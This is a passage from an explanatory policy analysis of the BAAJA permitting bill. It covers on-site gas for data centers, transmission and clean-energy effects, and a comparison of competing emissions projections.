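The 185 groups also objected to provisions on behind-the-meter power. They said the bill would let gas plants that serve data centers sell spare electricity to the grid, and services such as keeping generators ready for emergencies. The version the Senate passed, which *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* (Vincent, 2026) describes for the industry, appears to keep similar provisions.

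The extra income would make on-site gas more profitable. A 1-gigawatt plant that uses only 60 percent of its capacity for the data center could sell some of the rest. If sales raised its average use to 75 percent, it would emit about 630,000 metric tons more a year. The effect on total emissions would depend on which other plants ran less as a result, and they could fall if the gas plant displaced power from an old coal plant.

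Solar panels and batteries at a data center could earn money from the grid in the same way. But most developers who now want on-site power are planning gas plants, so gas would probably benefit more at first. The new grid charges could also push developers toward gas.

### How BAAJA helps cleaner power

Faster permits would help wind and solar mainly by speeding up new transmission lines. The windiest and sunniest places are often far from cities, while a gas plant can go almost anywhere with a pipeline. King and colleagues report that more than 2,000 gigawatts of power plants and storage were waiting to connect to the grid at the end of 2025, and that 85 percent of that capacity was renewables and storage. Developers will never build some of it, but the share shows that renewables and storage have the most to gain from a faster queue.

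King and colleagues project that BAAJA's transmission provisions will nearly triple the recent pace of building lines between regions and add 17 to 249 gigawatts of clean power by 2040. New lines can also carry power from existing gas and coal plants, so they don't guarantee a cleaner supply.

The bill has a separate part on geothermal leases and permits on federal land. This fits ACC's advice well, since geothermal plants run day and night and could serve data centers directly. The Institute for Progress also lists a licensing program for small hydropower projects.

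ACC lists advanced nuclear first among its preferred sources, but the September bill had no section devoted to it, judging by the Congressional Research Service's summary. New reactors may benefit from the changes to NEPA, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to review their environmental effects. They still need a safety license, and high costs have stopped more American reactors than environmental reviews have.

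According to Axios, the energy analyst Jane Flegal said the gas boom should prompt a closer look at the bureaucratic and cost barriers to powering AI with "clean firm" sources, such as nuclear and geothermal. ACC might respond in much the same way. BAAJA lowers some of the bureaucratic barriers, but most of these sources are not ready to supply several gigawatts in the next few years, and gas is likely to dominate on-site power until they are.

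### Wind and solar under the Trump administration

ACC wants permitting rules that treat all energy sources alike. Officials can still apply neutral rules unevenly, and wind and solar companies have complained of this since the Interior Department added layers of review for their projects in July 2025.

A hostile administration can hold up a wind farm more easily than a solar farm or an on-site gas plant in Texas. Most wind farms are on private land, but modern turbines are tall enough to need clearance from the Federal Aviation Administration, and some need permits because they may kill eagles. Many solar farms on private land need no federal permit.

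BAAJA's deadlines and its protection for permits already granted should help wind and solar developers too. In August 2025, the Interior Department stopped work on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm that had its federal permits and was about 80 percent complete. A judge let construction resume a month later. BAAJA should make it riskier for the government to stop permitted projects like this one.

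That protection does little for developers who can't get a permit. *The New Rules of Permitting* (Waxman, 2026) argued that the bill's most important clause determines whose decisions last. If the Trump administration approves gas projects and delays wind farms until January 2029, most of the protected permits will be for gas.

The September bill also had a rule against "disparate treatment" of energy technologies, which developers could enforce in court. A wind company might use it against the current administration. If courts enforce it, the rule would make permitting more neutral, but gas companies could also use it against a later president who wanted to phase out fossil fuels.

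BAAJA doesn't restore the wind and solar tax credits that Congress began phasing out in 2025. Researchers disagree about how much damage federal policy has done. In *Glass Half Full*, a paper for MIT's energy policy center, Bermel (2026) found that 74 percent of the clean capacity that would have been added from 2025 to 2035 under President Biden's policies would still get built under current law.

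The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that opposed BAAJA, made a much gloomier estimate: the country could lose 540 gigawatts of renewables because of the administration's policies, more than half of what the group had expected, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Trump’s energy policy could cost US 540 GW of renewables, says NRDC*. The gap between the two estimates probably comes partly from permitting barriers and tariffs, which are harder to model than tax credits.

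### What the law could do to emissions

King and colleagues at Rhodium Group modeled the whole US economy with and without the September bill. In *Projected Effects of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, the economics research institute Resources for the Future used a grid model that divides the country into 90 regions. Both studies found that the bill would reduce emissions.

Critics produced their own estimates. NRDC's *BAAJA Electric Sector Modeling* (2026) tested a favorable and an unfavorable case. Kircher, one of the two academics who disputed the bill's promised savings for households, defended his model in *Addressing criticisms of my BAAJA modeling* (2026). It compared the real energy system of 2025 with one in which BAAJA was already in force.

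| Study | What it covers | Projected effect of BAAJA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| King and colleagues | Whole US economy | 5 to 148 million metric tons less a year in 2040 |
| Resources for the Future | Power sector | About 1.8 billion metric tons less in total through 2041 |
| NRDC | Power sector | Modest cuts from better transmission, but an increase in the unfavorable case |
| Kircher | US energy system in 2025 | 85.7 percent chance of higher emissions |

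King and colleagues give a wide range because they tried different prices for gas and renewables, rates of economic growth and levels of gas exports. If gas is cheap and renewables are expensive, new power lines don't bring much new clean power. Even the largest cut, 148 million metric tons, is about 2.4 percent of current US greenhouse gas emissions.

Kircher's result depends heavily on the assumption that BAAJA would raise US fossil fuel production by 5 percent on average. The chance of higher emissions falls to 74.4 percent if the increase is 3 percent, and to 51.6 percent if there is no increase. Alex Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, objected that Kircher had assumed the increase instead of estimating it.

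Kircher replied that all energy models rest on assumptions and that forecasters had badly underestimated US oil and gas production after 2015. Both points are fair, but they don't show that BAAJA would raise production by 5 percent. He also took his critics' silence about the number as a sign that they found it plausible, which is a weak argument. The 85.7 percent figure reflects the assumption more than the likelihood that emissions would rise.

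NRDC's unfavorable case assumes cheaper gas, more demand from data centers, and barriers to clean energy that last through 2028. In its *Q&A* (2026) for newspaper editorial boards, NRDC said that power sector emissions would increase in this scenario if BAAJA passed. But NRDC did not run the same scenario without BAAJA, so its model can't show how much of the increase would come from the law. NRDC acknowledged that its assumptions "may not be fully attributable to BAAJA."

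NRDC's criticism of the other studies is stronger. It says they either ignore the administration's actions against renewables or assume that those actions will end once the bill passes. This could explain why Resources for the Future finds such large near-term cuts, roughly 200 million metric tons. NRDC also says the other studies credit BAAJA with all the benefits of regional grid planning, although a FERC rule, Order No. 1920, already requires much of that planning. But BAAJA would make the rule harder for a future commission to repeal.

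A delay until 2029 would not eliminate the benefits of new transmission. High-voltage interstate lines take about ten years to build on average, so most of the lines that BAAJA makes possible would open after Trump leaves office. But gas plants that open before then could run for decades.

The projections also leave out what happens to exported gas. When another country burns American gas, the emissions don't appear in US totals. These exports could add to global warming or reduce it, depending on whether the gas replaces renewables or coal.

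Some opponents objected to the law even if it lowers emissions. Oil Change International's *BAAJA's Epic Climate Fail* (2026) responded to the Rhodium study by arguing that slightly lower emissions are not enough when the world needs to cut them rapidly to zero. That is a reason for a better law, but it doesn't show that the country would have emitted less without this one.

The cuts could disappear if BAAJA leads developers to build many more gas plants than they otherwise would. At 3.8 million metric tons a year per gigawatt, about 39 extra gigawatts of on-site gas would cancel the largest cut that King and colleagues project for 2040. Less than 1.5 extra gigawatts would cancel the smallest cut, and the gas plant at GW Ranch alone is far larger than that.
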